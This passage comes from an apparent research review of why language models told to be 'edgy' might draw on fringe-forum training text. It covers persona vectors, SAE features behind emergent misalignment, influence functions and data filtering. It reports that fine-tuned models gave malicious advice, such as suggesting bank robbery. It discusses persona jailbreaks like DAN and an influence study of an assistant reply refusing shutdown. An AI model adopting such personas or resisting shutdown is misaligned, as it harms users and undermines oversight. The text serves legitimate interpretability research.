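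Vectors from the base model could still steer the finished assistant, so post-training doesn't erase the directions, but it does change how strongly the model responds to them. After supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example dialogues, the impolite vector had less effect and the other three had more. The evil and sycophantic vectors weakened only after preference training, in which the model learns to favour the better of two replies. These results measure the effect of steering, not how rude or malicious the model was by default. Another open model, Apertus-8B, showed less suppression overall, so the pattern may depend on the training recipe.

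If the pattern holds, different stages of post-training suppress different parts of edginess. Example dialogues mainly teach a polite register, and preference training mainly discourages malice and flattery. An edgy instruction asks the model to drop the polite register, so impoliteness is probably easier to restore than malice. The instruction doesn't ask for malice, but malice might return anyway, since the evil and impolite vectors changed in parallel during pretraining and the researchers suspect that the two are linked. All of this is inferred from steering, and a prompt may not affect the model the way an added vector does. Measuring how far the edgy instruction moves the activations along each vector would be one way to check.

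### The features behind emergent misalignment

A persona vector can only find a trait that somebody thought to look for. An SAE instead approximates each activation vector as a sum of learned directions,

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i(h)\,d_i,$$

where $b$ is a constant, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $a_i(h) \ge 0$ is how active the feature is. Nearly all the $a_i$ are zero for any given token, which tends to make the features easier to interpret.

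Wang and colleagues used an SAE to explain emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 questions at a time with bad answers, in eight areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and separately on insecure code. Models trained on correct answers served as controls. The bad-advice models went wrong far outside their subject. One of them, trained on incorrect car advice, suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. The researchers then looked for the features responsible:

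1. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, with 64 features active per token.
2. They ran the original and the misaligned models on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen. They left the system message out of the average.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features and kept the 40 that most increased misalignment.
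4. They tuned the steering strength for each of the 40, allowing at most 10 percent incoherent replies, and ended up with ten features.

Turning these features up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning them down made the misaligned models behave better. The "toxic persona" feature had the strongest effect but ranked only tenth by increase in activation, and one of the final ten features ranked 573rd. A feature whose activation changes a lot may therefore matter less than one whose activation changes a little, so the steering step is needed.

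The toxic persona feature also helps explain why narrow training has such broad effects. Turning up the feature in the original GPT-4o made the model better at predicting the bad advice in every dataset. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore tends to strengthen the feature, which also affects replies on other subjects.

Most of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, satire or fiction, and their effects differ. The toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Models trained on obviously bad advice gave more absurd answers than models trained on subtly bad advice, and their "sarcasm in fiction" feature was more active. Edginess may likewise combine several features, with one producing mockery and another hostility.

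#### How the features got their names

Wang and colleagues named each feature by reading the texts that activated it most. The toxic persona feature responded to quotations from morally questionable characters, but the web examples they printed don't come from fringe forums. One quotes prisoners of war joking about their attacks, one is a satirical history of Texas, and one reports on an Australian award for sexist remarks.

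That is weak evidence against a role for fringe-forum text. The researchers interpreted the features using WebText and a public set of chatbot conversations rather than the SAE's training data. WebText consists of pages linked from Reddit and probably contains few fringe-forum threads, so the researchers had little chance of seeing whether a feature responded even more strongly to /pol/.

The chatbot conversations are more relevant to edgy instructions. Three of the sarcasm features responded most strongly when users told the assistant to be sarcastic. The toxic persona feature responded fairly specifically to "persona jailbreaks", such as the DAN prompts. In pairs of one persona jailbreak and one ordinary request, it was more active on the jailbreak about 96 percent of the time. It also distinguished persona jailbreaks from other kinds of jailbreak 93 percent of the time. An instruction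 to be politically incorrect is milder than a typical jailbreak, but it may well activate some of the same features.

The reasoning models that mentioned an "edgy persona" after training on wrong answers had not been told to be edgy. The phrase suggests that the models associate bad answers with an edgy character. It doesn't show where that character came from, since the models also mentioned DAN, a persona from jailbreak prompts.

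#### Whether the method works on open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models. They chose 126 features with suspicious-looking labels from those that had increased most. Of these, 25 caused misalignment when turned up. The strongest, the jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B, made 62 percent of replies misaligned, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning.

They also steered three of the models with features drawn at random from the same high-ranking pool. At each feature's best strength, the random features produced misaligned replies 0.06 to 0.20 percent of the time on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the chosen features. So the labels were informative, even though four out of five chosen features did nothing. A feature's rank didn't predict its effect, and most of the top 200 features concerned things like the structure of the conversation.

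Features found in a fine-tuned model may not explain how a prompted one behaves. Li, Dai and colleagues found that a model given an evil prompt misbehaves on different questions from a fine-tuned one. They also challenged the idea that misalignment has a single direction. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, but those for bad medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned replies from 4.5 to 1.3 percent, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3 percent.

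Fine-tuning may also damage the model's ability to tell characters apart. Costa and Vicente gave several versions of Qwen3-235B a variety of persona prompts and found that the activations spanned fewer dimensions in the misaligned version, especially in the last layers. A prompt can't cause that kind of damage because it doesn't change the model's parameters, so the effect of an edgy instruction should be analyzed separately, on the unmodified model.

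### What studies of prompted models have found

No published study seems to have compared SAE features under edgy, rude and neutral instructions. Two studies from 2026 come fairly close.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used system prompts to give three open models 275 roles and 240 traits, and computed a vector for each role and trait. In Llama 3.3 70B, the five traits least similar to the default assistant were "edgy", "petty", "irreverent", "sarcastic" and "flippant". At least in that model, someone who gives an instruction to be edgy is therefore requesting something close to the opposite of what post-training produced.

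The main differences between characters seem to come from pretraining. When the researchers ran the base version of Gemma 2 27B on the finished assistant's role-play, the roles varied along nearly the same main axes as they did in the assistant itself.

Moving a model away from its assistant persona doesn't necessarily make it write like a forum user. When Lu and colleagues steered Llama and Gemma far from that persona, the models became mystical and theatrical. Distance from the assistant is also a poor guide to which character has replaced it. The "angel" and "demon" personas were about equally far from it, but the demon gave more harmful answers. If an edgy instruction does produce forum language, it must do something more specific than weaken the assistant persona.

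The other study, *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), looks at individual features in Gemma 3 4B. It compares the model as the default assistant, as a storyteller and in four roles: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog. The roles kept many of the assistant's features. One that makes the model validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the assistant and for every role. The roles also added features for tone and subject matter, and others that the researchers link to an "immersive simulation mode", in which the model speaks as the character instead of describing it.

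An edgy model may similarly be the usual assistant with a few features added. That would fit the earlier suggestion that an assistant can be edgy on request without changing its other traits. But all four roles were harmless, and a role that conflicts with the assistant's values might suppress more of the assistant's usual features.

The immersive mode sometimes started without any role-play prompt. One of its features was active in 4.3 percent of the assistant's samples overall, but in up to 23 percent when users expressed stress and 16 percent when they expressed anger. In such cases, the assistant's replies could include stage directions and other theatrical language. Users' hostility might therefore push a model out of its usual voice as well as give it words to copy. This is another reason to test edgy instructions in both clean and hostile threads.

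### Comparing edgy, rude and neutral instructions

The same tools can compare prompts instead of fine-tuned models. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) takes the difference between average activations on texts with and without a personality trait, decomposes it with an SAE, and ranks the resulting features. To apply this method to edgy instructions, the texts would be the same questions under different system prompts, and the ranking needs a control for rudeness.

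The results depend on which part of the text is measured. Wang and colleagues left out the system message because it is a fixed text. Leaving it out makes sense here too, since a feature for the phrase "politically incorrect" will respond to any instruction that contains it. Measuring during the reply causes a different problem. Once the model has written slang, features that respond to slang will be active because of that slang, whether or not they helped produce it.

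One solution is to measure at the last token before the reply, when the model has processed only the instruction and the question. Danilov and colleagues found that this position carried many of the features that distinguish characters, with 18 at an early layer and 83 at a middle one. Another solution is to supply the same plain reply after every instruction and average the measurements over its tokens, so that any difference must come from the instruction.

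Let $Z_i(p)$ be the average activation of feature $i$ under instruction $p$, over all the test questions. With $e$, $r$ and $n$ for edgy, rude and neutral, a simple score is

$$s_i = Z_i(e) - \max\big(Z_i(r),\, Z_i(n)\big).$$

It is positive only if the feature is more active under the edgy instruction than under either of the other two. The values below are illustrative.

| Feature | Neutral | Rude | Edgy | Edgy minus neutral | $s_i$ |
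|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.6 | −0.2 |
| Contempt for the news media | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Mentions of political correctness | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Mock advice | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The feature for insults would rank first if the edgy instruction were compared only with the neutral one, but it ranks last when the rude control is included. The feature for political correctness still scores high, perhaps only because the instruction uses that phrase. Danilov and colleagues dealt with this problem by rewording their prompts, for example from "You are" to "Respond as", and dropping most features that were not active in at least 40 percent of samples under each version. An edgy instruction could be reworded as "say what polite people won't", which doesn't mention politics.

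Researchers then name each remaining feature by reading the documents that activate it most, which is subjective. One person might call a feature "contempt for the news media" and another might call it "political sarcasm", and the name affects whether the feature seems related to forums. It helps if the people naming a feature don't know which instruction raised it. It also helps to measure the feature's average activation on equal-sized samples from each comparison source, including /pol/, ordinary Reddit, opinion columns, villain dialogue and "uncensored AI" role-play. A feature that averages 2.2 on /pol/ and 2.1 on opinion columns isn't specific to forums, even if the ten documents that activate it most all come from /pol/.

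The SAE may also lack a separate feature for the forum register if its training data contained little forum text, and may instead spread that register over several broader features. A forum vector computed directly from posts is a useful second check.

### Suppressing the features

To find out whether a feature matters, researchers can remove its contribution while the model answers under the edgy instruction:

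$$h \leftarrow h - a_i(h)\,d_i.$$

Researchers then score the replies for forum register, as in the prompt test. Suppose 2 percent of replies are forum-like under the neutral instruction and 8 percent under the edgy one. If suppressing the feature lowers the edgy figure to 3 percent, it removes five of the six percentage points the instruction added. Suppressing random features that are about equally active should leave the figure near 8 percent. They also need to check coherence and refusals, because nonsense or refusals would also lower the share of forum-like replies.

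The forum score could fall just because the replies become less rude, so researchers should also suppress the feature under the rude instruction. If the replies stay rude but lose the board slang and the sneering at outsiders, the feature represents something closer to the forum register. If they become polite, it represents rudeness in general.

Suppressing one feature at a time can miss an effect that several features share. Danilov and colleagues found that suppressing the two clearest features in the immersive mode had the strongest effect when they did it to both together. Turning a feature up also tests something different from turning it down. Vetter and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, turning down the features that were best at causing misalignment didn't reliably reverse it. Researchers studying an edgy instruction would want to test both whether removing the feature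 makes the forum register disappear and whether raising the feature under a neutral instruction is enough to produce it.

A feature could pass both tests even if the model didn't learn it from forum text. If the feature activates equally on /pol/ threads and fictional villains' speeches, suppressing it would remove the forum style whether the model learned the feature from the threads, the speeches or both.

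## Tracing edgy replies back to training documents

Researchers can look for the training documents behind an edgy reply by searching the corpus for the reply's exact phrases, retrieving documents that activate the same features in the model, estimating each document's effect from the model's gradients, or retraining the model without some of the documents. Retraining takes far more compute than the other methods, but they produce only lists of candidate documents, and finding out how useful such a list is takes some work.

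### Searching for exact phrases

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, built a tool that finds passages in a model's reply that occur word for word in its training data. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens from every stage of training. Its index lists each position in the corpus in sorted order of the text that follows it. All copies of a phrase therefore sit next to one another, and the tool can look them up much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. A typical reply takes about 4.5 seconds:

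1. The tool finds the longest stretches of the reply that occur at least once in the training data. A stretch can't run across a full stop or a line break.
2. It keeps only the most distinctive ones, judged by how rare their tokens are when multiplied together. For a reply of $L$ tokens, it keeps $0.05L$ stretches, rounded up.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch and ranks them by the words they share with the whole conversation.

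These rules suit long answers better than forum talk. The invented egg reply is about 30 tokens long, so the tool would keep only two stretches of it. It would probably drop "stay asleep" in favor of a longer run of ordinary words, such as "out their press release", which could come from anywhere. A researcher would do better to query the underlying index directly and count every occurrence of a phrase by source and by training stage. If a phrase turned up mostly in the example dialogues, post-training would be a more likely source than the forums.

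A match shows only that the phrase was in the training data, and Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the reply. A missing match is even weaker evidence, because a model can reword what it has learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this with code snippets whose variables had been renamed, and each new name broke the match with the original. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 29.7 to 45.3 percentage points lower on a measure of how highly it ranked the true source. Rewording would also make it hard to trace an edgy reply that applies a forum's stock complaint to a new subject.

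### Retrieving documents by feature activation

Feature activation can connect texts that share an attitude but few words. Wang and colleagues used it to name the toxic persona feature, and Vetter and colleagues used it to look for the origins of 23 features that make open models malicious when turned up. For a document $y$ of $T$ tokens, they averaged the activation of feature $i$ over the whole text:

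$$Z_i(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_i(y_t).$$

They computed this for one million web documents from the Common Crawl portion of Dolma 3, which took up to eight days for the largest of the four models. They then examined the 1,000 highest-ranking documents for each feature.

Stories and descriptions of villains recurred across the models, as did texts about domination and harmful agency, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports of vigilantes that presented harm as self-defence. The documents retrieved using sarcasm features covered very different subjects but shared a tone of mockery and cynical criticism.

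Some of these features are close to what a user asks for when telling a model to be edgy. In Gemma 3 27B, one feature responds to requests for a particular style or character, such as a sarcastic one, and turning it up made 11.67 percent of replies misaligned. Another responds to phrases that challenge conventional wisdom, and turning it up made 7.50 percent of replies misaligned.

Vetter and colleagues then tested whether the documents could produce the behaviour. Fine-tuning each model on the raw top 1,000 documents for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases. They tested three features more fully, pairing the documents with generated questions and removing web clutter but keeping the original content and tone. They also had GPT-4o-mini write new dialogues based on the documents. The results for Gemma 3 27B, with 1,000 examples and the same learning rate each time, were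 as follows.

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned replies | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents retrieved for the feature | 4.58% | 32.08% |
| Human-written documents chosen at random | 1.67% | 37.08% |
| Synthetic dialogues based on the retrieved documents | 10.42% | 9.58% |
| Synthetic dialogues based on random documents | 3.96% | 8.75% |

The 4.58 percent was the highest rate for human-written documents in any model, but so many replies were incoherent that Vetter and colleagues did not count it as a success. The synthetic dialogues worked much better, and those based on the retrieved documents worked better than those based on random ones, so both content and format matter. Across the two Gemma models, the odds of a misaligned reply were 2.32 times as high with the retrieved documents as with random ones (95 percent confidence interval 1.53 to 3.51). The true uncertainty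 is larger, because all the replies in each condition came from one fine-tuned model answering only eight questions.

Fine-tuning a finished assistant on 1,000 web pages is also very different from pretraining a model on them, so the failure of the human-written documents doesn't rule out that such text can teach a model a persona. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may instead attach a persona the model learned in pretraining to the assistant's role. If so, an edgy instruction might do something similar without any training.

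### What the absence of forums means

Vetter and colleagues don't list forum threads among the main kinds of top document, but their corpus may have held hardly any. They give no count. If fringe forums supplied 1 document in 40,000, roughly the rate for Kiwi Farms in the original Dolma, a million documents would include about 25. Even if all 25 ranked in the top 1,000 for some feature, they would make up only 2.5 percent of the list, and most of the documents could still be blogs, opinion posts and fandom pages. The actual number could be higher or lower, because the filters for Dolma 3 had already removed most of the crawl and the sample weighted all 24 topics equally.

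Averaging over the whole document also lowers the ranking of threads. Suppose a 2,000-token thread contains one 100-token rant with an activation of 5, and nothing else in the thread activates the feature. The thread's average is 0.25, so it ranks below a 300-token blog post with an activation of 1 throughout.

The fine-tuning test was even less favourable to forum text. One of the prompts for selecting documents gave lower scores to texts that contained usernames or didn't introduce their own subject. Another reserved the lowest score for answers with faults such as reading like a forum post. Few threads of one-line replies would have passed both, so the failure of the human-written documents is very weak evidence about forums.

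A fairer test would cut /pol/ threads, ordinary Reddit threads, opinion posts and villain stories to the same length, add equal numbers of each to the corpus, and count how many of each reach the top 1,000. If the /pol/ threads were still missing, that would be good evidence against a strong link between the feature and the forum.

### Estimating influence from gradients

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if a particular document had more or less weight in its training. They come from statistics, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, scaled them up to language models with as many as 52 billion parameters. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters, let $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ be its loss on document $z$, which is a measure of how badly it predicts the text, and let $f(\theta)$ be the behaviour of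 interest, such as the log-probability of a particular edgy reply. The influence of $z$ on $f$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta).$$

- $\nabla_\theta f(\theta)$ is the direction in which changing the parameters would make the reply more likely fastest.
- $-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ is the direction in which training on $z$ pushes the parameters.
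- $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss over the whole corpus curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the push in directions where the rest of the data holds the parameters firmly in place.

A positive score means giving $z$ more weight would make the reply more likely. For a corpus of $N$ documents, the estimated effect of adding another copy of $z$ is $\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$, and the estimated effect of removing $z$ is $-\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$.

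In an invented model with two parameters, suppose $\nabla f = (2, 1)$, $\nabla\mathcal{L} = (-1, 1)$, and $H$ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. Training on the document raises the first parameter, which favours the reply, and lowers the second, which works against it. The score is $2 - 0.25 = 1.75$ with the Hessian, compared with $2 - 1 = 1$ without it, because the loss curves more steeply in the second parameter and the document moves it only a quarter as far as the first.

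For a model with a billion parameters, $H$ has $10^{18}$ entries, so nobody can compute it in full. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and represents its part of $H$ with much smaller matrices. They still had to compute a gradient for every training sequence they considered, and they could search only a fraction of the corpus.

One of the study's tests used a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential sequences shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential sequence was a science-fiction scene in which a crew is about to leave their spaceship's computer, and another top sequence described a man close to death in a desert. Documents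 that share an edgy reply's attitude but not its words may be as influential as those that share its words, and a phrase search would miss them.

Grosse and colleagues found that role-play in general drew mostly on examples or descriptions of similar behaviour in the training data, which they took as a sign of imitation. This fits the idea that an edgy model imitates edgy writers, but doesn't show which ones. They also found that a training sequence had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the reply. A forum thread that opens with a news story and continues with sneers has this order, but an article that quotes the sneer before explaining the story may not.

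#### Choosing what to trace

The formula needs a behaviour $f$, and the probability of one edgy reply is a poor choice. It will pick out documents about eggs and documents that make the reply more likely under any instruction. A better choice for a reply $r$ to a question $q$ is the difference between its log-probabilities under the edgy and neutral instructions:

$$f(\theta) = \ln p_\theta(r \mid e, q) - \ln p_\theta(r \mid n, q).$$

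Documents that make the reply equally more likely under both instructions then cancel out. Adding up the scores of all the forum documents $F$ gives a rough estimate of $\Delta$ on a log-probability scale, without any retraining:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{z \in F} \mathcal{I}_f(z).$$

This inference from the formula has a serious weakness. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the sum of many documents' scores doesn't equal the effect of removing them as a group. Deleting one of 10,000 similar threads may change almost nothing, even though deleting all of them changes a good deal.

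Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, offer another way to avoid matching on surface wording. They replace the reply with a direction $v$ inside the model, such as a persona vector or an SAE feature:

$$f(\theta) = v \cdot a_\ell(x;\theta),$$

where $a_\ell(x;\theta)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for a test input $x$. The influence score then estimates how much a document contributes to the activity of that direction. For the present question, $x$ could be a question under the edgy instruction and $v$ the edgy vector with its rudeness removed.

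Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned, then removed the examples that their method, Concept Influence, ranked highest and retrained the model. Concept Influence changed the model's "evil" score more effectively than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. They also derived faster versions by dropping terms from the formula. The simplest keeps only the product of $v$ and the document's activation, which is nearly what Vetter and colleagues used to rank web pages. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while the full method took 1,170 seconds. The faster versions did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many of the tests.

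The shortcut can fail when a document strongly activates the direction but contains nothing new to the model. Such a document ranks high even though training on it would change the model very little. Misaligned examples that make up half of a small dataset may also be much easier to find than forum threads that make up a tiny fraction of a web crawl.

### How far to trust the rankings

*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reported that influence functions performed poorly in most settings. Studies from autumn 2026 are more encouraging, but also give reasons not to take a list of top-ranked documents at face value.

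Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on cases where they knew which training sentences mattered. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the test cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. Then they counted how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential came from the removed set. With the best method and the largest models, the share was up to 86 percent for phrases like "there are few", 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself", and 35 percent for facts.

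Most of the other top sentences were still relevant in some way. For facts about two entities, such as Paris and France, many of these sentences mentioned only one. A list of top documents for an edgy reply could therefore contain few forum threads even if the reply depended on such threads. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of their results may be due to chance.

A model can also learn a pattern from text that doesn't contain it. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 15 grammatical patterns in small models trained on Wikipedia. For each pattern, they removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain it and retrained the models. This lowered accuracy by a median of about 12 percentage points more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. For the five patterns common enough to compare,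 it also lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern. Tone may differ from grammar, but a model could plausibly learn much of a forum's tone from sarcastic comments and conspiracy blogs that use none of its slang.

Studies disagree on whether the scores predict the effect of deleting data. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, which made about 45 percent of its replies to test questions misaligned. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained the model, repeating this 12 times for each method of choosing which examples to remove.

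| Examples removed | Misaligned replies |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| The fifth that a harmfulness classifier rated worst | about 45% |
| The fifth that the classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

All the examples were bad advice, but some did much more damage than others, and influence scores identified the most damaging ones better than the classifier did. By analogy, the most toxic forum posts may not be the ones that teach a model to be edgy. The scores worked less well on models other than the one used to compute them, so a ranking from an open model may not apply to Grok.

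Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a less favourable result in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, which studied how four models learn to decline questions that have no reliable answer. Deleting the 2.5 percent of fine-tuning examples scored as most influential, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Rewriting the answers in the same examples had strong effects, larger than those of rewriting random examples. The influence scores identified examples that could strongly affect the models, but didn't reliably predict what deleting them would do.

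The amount of data deleted may explain part of the disagreement, since Paulo and colleagues removed a share eight times as large from a much more uniform dataset. Deletion can also have little effect in pretraining. Matlin and colleagues report that in the IF-Guide study, removing the 10 percent of documents that most influenced toxic text reduced a small model's toxicity by at most 10 percent.

The results also depend on the attribution method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned models. The methods use gradients, internal activations, separate embedding models or shared words. Methods of the same type agreed fairly well about which of two documents mattered more, but methods of different types agreed much less. Keyword matching often matched boilerplate in the prompts. Gradient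 methods sometimes grouped safety refusals with statements about the model's knowledge cutoff, presumably because both are ways of not answering. Edgy replies should therefore be traced with at least two types of method, and a link to forum text is more credible if more than one type finds it.

### A worked case

Suppose a researcher collects 200 replies from a model told to be edgy and retrieves the 100 highest-ranked training documents for each, which gives 20,000 results, counting repeats. Using the same questions, she does the same for 200 neutral replies and for 200 replies that are rude but not political or contrarian. The training corpus has 10 million documents, 5,000 of them from fringe forums. All these numbers are illustrative.

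| Set of documents | From fringe forums | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole corpus | 5,000 of 10 million | 0.05% |
| Top documents for neutral replies | 20 of 20,000 | 0.1% |
| Top documents for rude replies | 500 of 20,000 | 2.5% |
| Top documents for edgy replies | 600 of 20,000 | 3.0% |

Forum documents are 60 times as common in the results for edgy replies as in the corpus, but only 1.2 times as common as in the results for rude replies. Nearly all of the increase therefore comes with rudeness alone.

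Even the remaining half a percentage point may not be real. The same document can appear in many lists, so the 20,000 places aren't independent. If they were, the gap would be about three standard errors, which is clearly significant. But if a single long thread took 80 of the 600 places and never appeared for rude replies, leaving it out would cut the edgy share to 2.6 percent. The researcher should report the number of distinct documents and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole questions rather than single places.

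If forum documents made up only 0.4 percent of those retrieved for the rude replies, their 3 percent share for the edgy replies would be 7.5 times as high. That would be a good reason to test the forum documents by retraining, but it would not prove that the edgy replies depend on them. The other 97 percent of the documents retrieved for the edgy replies also need explaining. If opinion blogs made up 40 percent of those, against 10 percent for the rude replies, the blogs would be at least as good a candidate.

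A list of 100 documents may also miss most of the influence. Grosse and colleagues found that influence was spread over many training sequences. The researcher can check this by scoring a random sample of all forum documents and using it to estimate their total influence.

### Retraining with and without forum text

To settle whether edgy replies draw on fringe-forum text, researchers could train matched models with and without that text and compare their replies to the same instruction to be edgy. The design below adds controls from the attribution studies.

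Researchers first mark the forum documents using the domain list, the archives and the phrase search. They then train several versions of the model, replacing any text they remove with ordinary text so that every version trains on the same number of tokens.

| Removed from the training data | What the version shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The full effect of the edgy instruction |
| Forum documents | How much of the effect depends on them |
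| Random documents of similar length and topic | How much any removal of that size matters |
| Equally rude documents from elsewhere | Whether forum text matters more than other rude text |
| Villain fiction and "uncensored AI" role-play | How much depends on fictional characters |
| Forum documents, villain fiction and role-play | Whether the sources can stand in for one another |

All versions should have the same architecture, training schedule and post-training, and the example dialogues used in post-training should contain no forum language. Researchers should test each version before and after post-training, using the neutral, rude, edgy and forum-named instructions.

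Before interpreting the edgy replies, researchers need to check that removing the forum text worked. The model trained without it should be worse than the full model at predicting new forum posts and at imitating 4chan on request, but about as good at predicting other casual writing. If it imitates 4chan just as well, the corpus probably still contains plenty of the forum's language in quotations, comments and copies, and a small $\Delta$ would mean little.

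One model of each version isn't enough, because two models trained on the same data can differ by chance. Suppose the increase in forum-likeness from the neutral to the edgy instruction has a standard deviation of 4 points across training runs. With three runs per version, the 95 percent margin of error on $\Delta$ is about 9 points, which is small enough to detect the 18-point effect in the earlier example but not a 5-point one. With 12 runs per version, the margin is about 3.4 points. Starting matched models from the same random parameters and showing them the shared data in the same order may reduce the noise.

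Training six versions three times each, at the scale of the 4chan experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues, would take at most about 3,500 processor-hours. Training each version twelve times would take about 13,800. Models of that size may be too weak to follow an edgy instruction reliably. If so, researchers would have to use the short document about a politically incorrect columnist or train larger models.

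An alternative that requires less compute is to copy a partly trained model and add forum text to the midtraining data for only some of the copies. This would show whether forum text added late in training can strengthen the response to an edgy instruction, but not whether an existing model's response depends on forum text from earlier in its training.

Researchers should also run the attribution methods on the full model and record the predictions before training the other models. If the estimated influence of forum text predicts the measured $\Delta$, they can use attribution with more confidence on models that are too large to retrain. A large $\Delta$ would still not show which feature of the forum text mattered, such as the slang, the politics or the habit of answering every claim with contempt. Separating these would require training more models with only some of the threads removed.

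The version with both sources removed is needed to detect whether each source makes up for the loss of the other. Suppose the edgy instruction raises forum-likeness by 55 points in the full model, 52 without forum text, 51 without villain fiction and role-play, and 20 without either source. Removing one source lowers the effect by only 3 or 4 points, but removing both lowers it by 35.

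## Removing fringe text before training

Developers who don't want a model to sound like a fringe forum can remove text from such forums before training. They can block whole web domains, drop documents that a word list or classifier flags, mask individual tokens, or rewrite the offending passages. No published study seems to have measured how any of these methods changes a model's response to an instruction to be edgy. The available evidence concerns general toxicity or specialist knowledge.

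### What each method would miss or wrongly remove

Blocking domains is easy, but the audits of training data suggest that it misses much of a forum's language. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports and found a blacklist of web addresses for only one model family, Falcon. The developers of ten others, including GPT-4, Claude and Grok-2, described no filtering of harmful text.

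A document filter checks a page's text and drops the whole page if it fails. Masking is more precise because it targets individual tokens. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested two versions in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. Loss masking keeps the flagged tokens as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so they never reach the model. Rewriting changes a passage's wording and is meant to keep its meaning.

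The table shows what each method would probably do to five kinds of text. These are inferences from how the methods work.

| Text | Blocking domains | Dropping documents | Masking tokens | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thread on a forum's own site | Removes it | Removes it if it is abusive enough | Hides slurs and slang, keeps sneers in ordinary words | Keeps the claims in politer words |
| Copy of the thread on an unlisted archive | Misses it | Same as for the original | Same as for the original | Same as for the original |
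| News report or study that quotes the thread | Keeps it | May remove it | Hides the abuse, keeps the explanation | Softens the quotation, so the criticism makes less sense |
| Polite essay with the thread's conspiracy theory | Keeps it unless the site is on the list | Misses it | Mostly misses it | Leaves it alone |
| Friends using a reclaimed slur | Keeps it | May remove it | Hides the slur | May replace their dialect with standard English |

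Existing filters make such mistakes. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four of them: a list of slurs, the list of mainly sexual words used to filter C4, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They collected 72,659 web sentences that at least one filter had flagged. C4's list flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The slur list flagged 3.5 percent and 5.7 percent respectively, so which groups lose the most text depends on the filter.

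Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences for the audit and would have kept 88.5 percent of those the filters flagged. That share might be lower for ordinary web text, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

Filters also miss a lot. None of the four flagged a sentence that accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in foreign voters. The students considered it a political viewpoint worth keeping, a reasonable choice for a general corpus. But a model could learn such a claim from civil text and repeat it when a user tells it to distrust the mainstream.

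Filters are especially likely to remove counter-speech, which answers or criticises abuse, because it often repeats the abusive words. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) shows that teaching a system to distinguish using a slur from mentioning one reduces this error. The study also notes that people can use quotation to disguise what they mean, so a filter that spares every quotation would let some abuse through.

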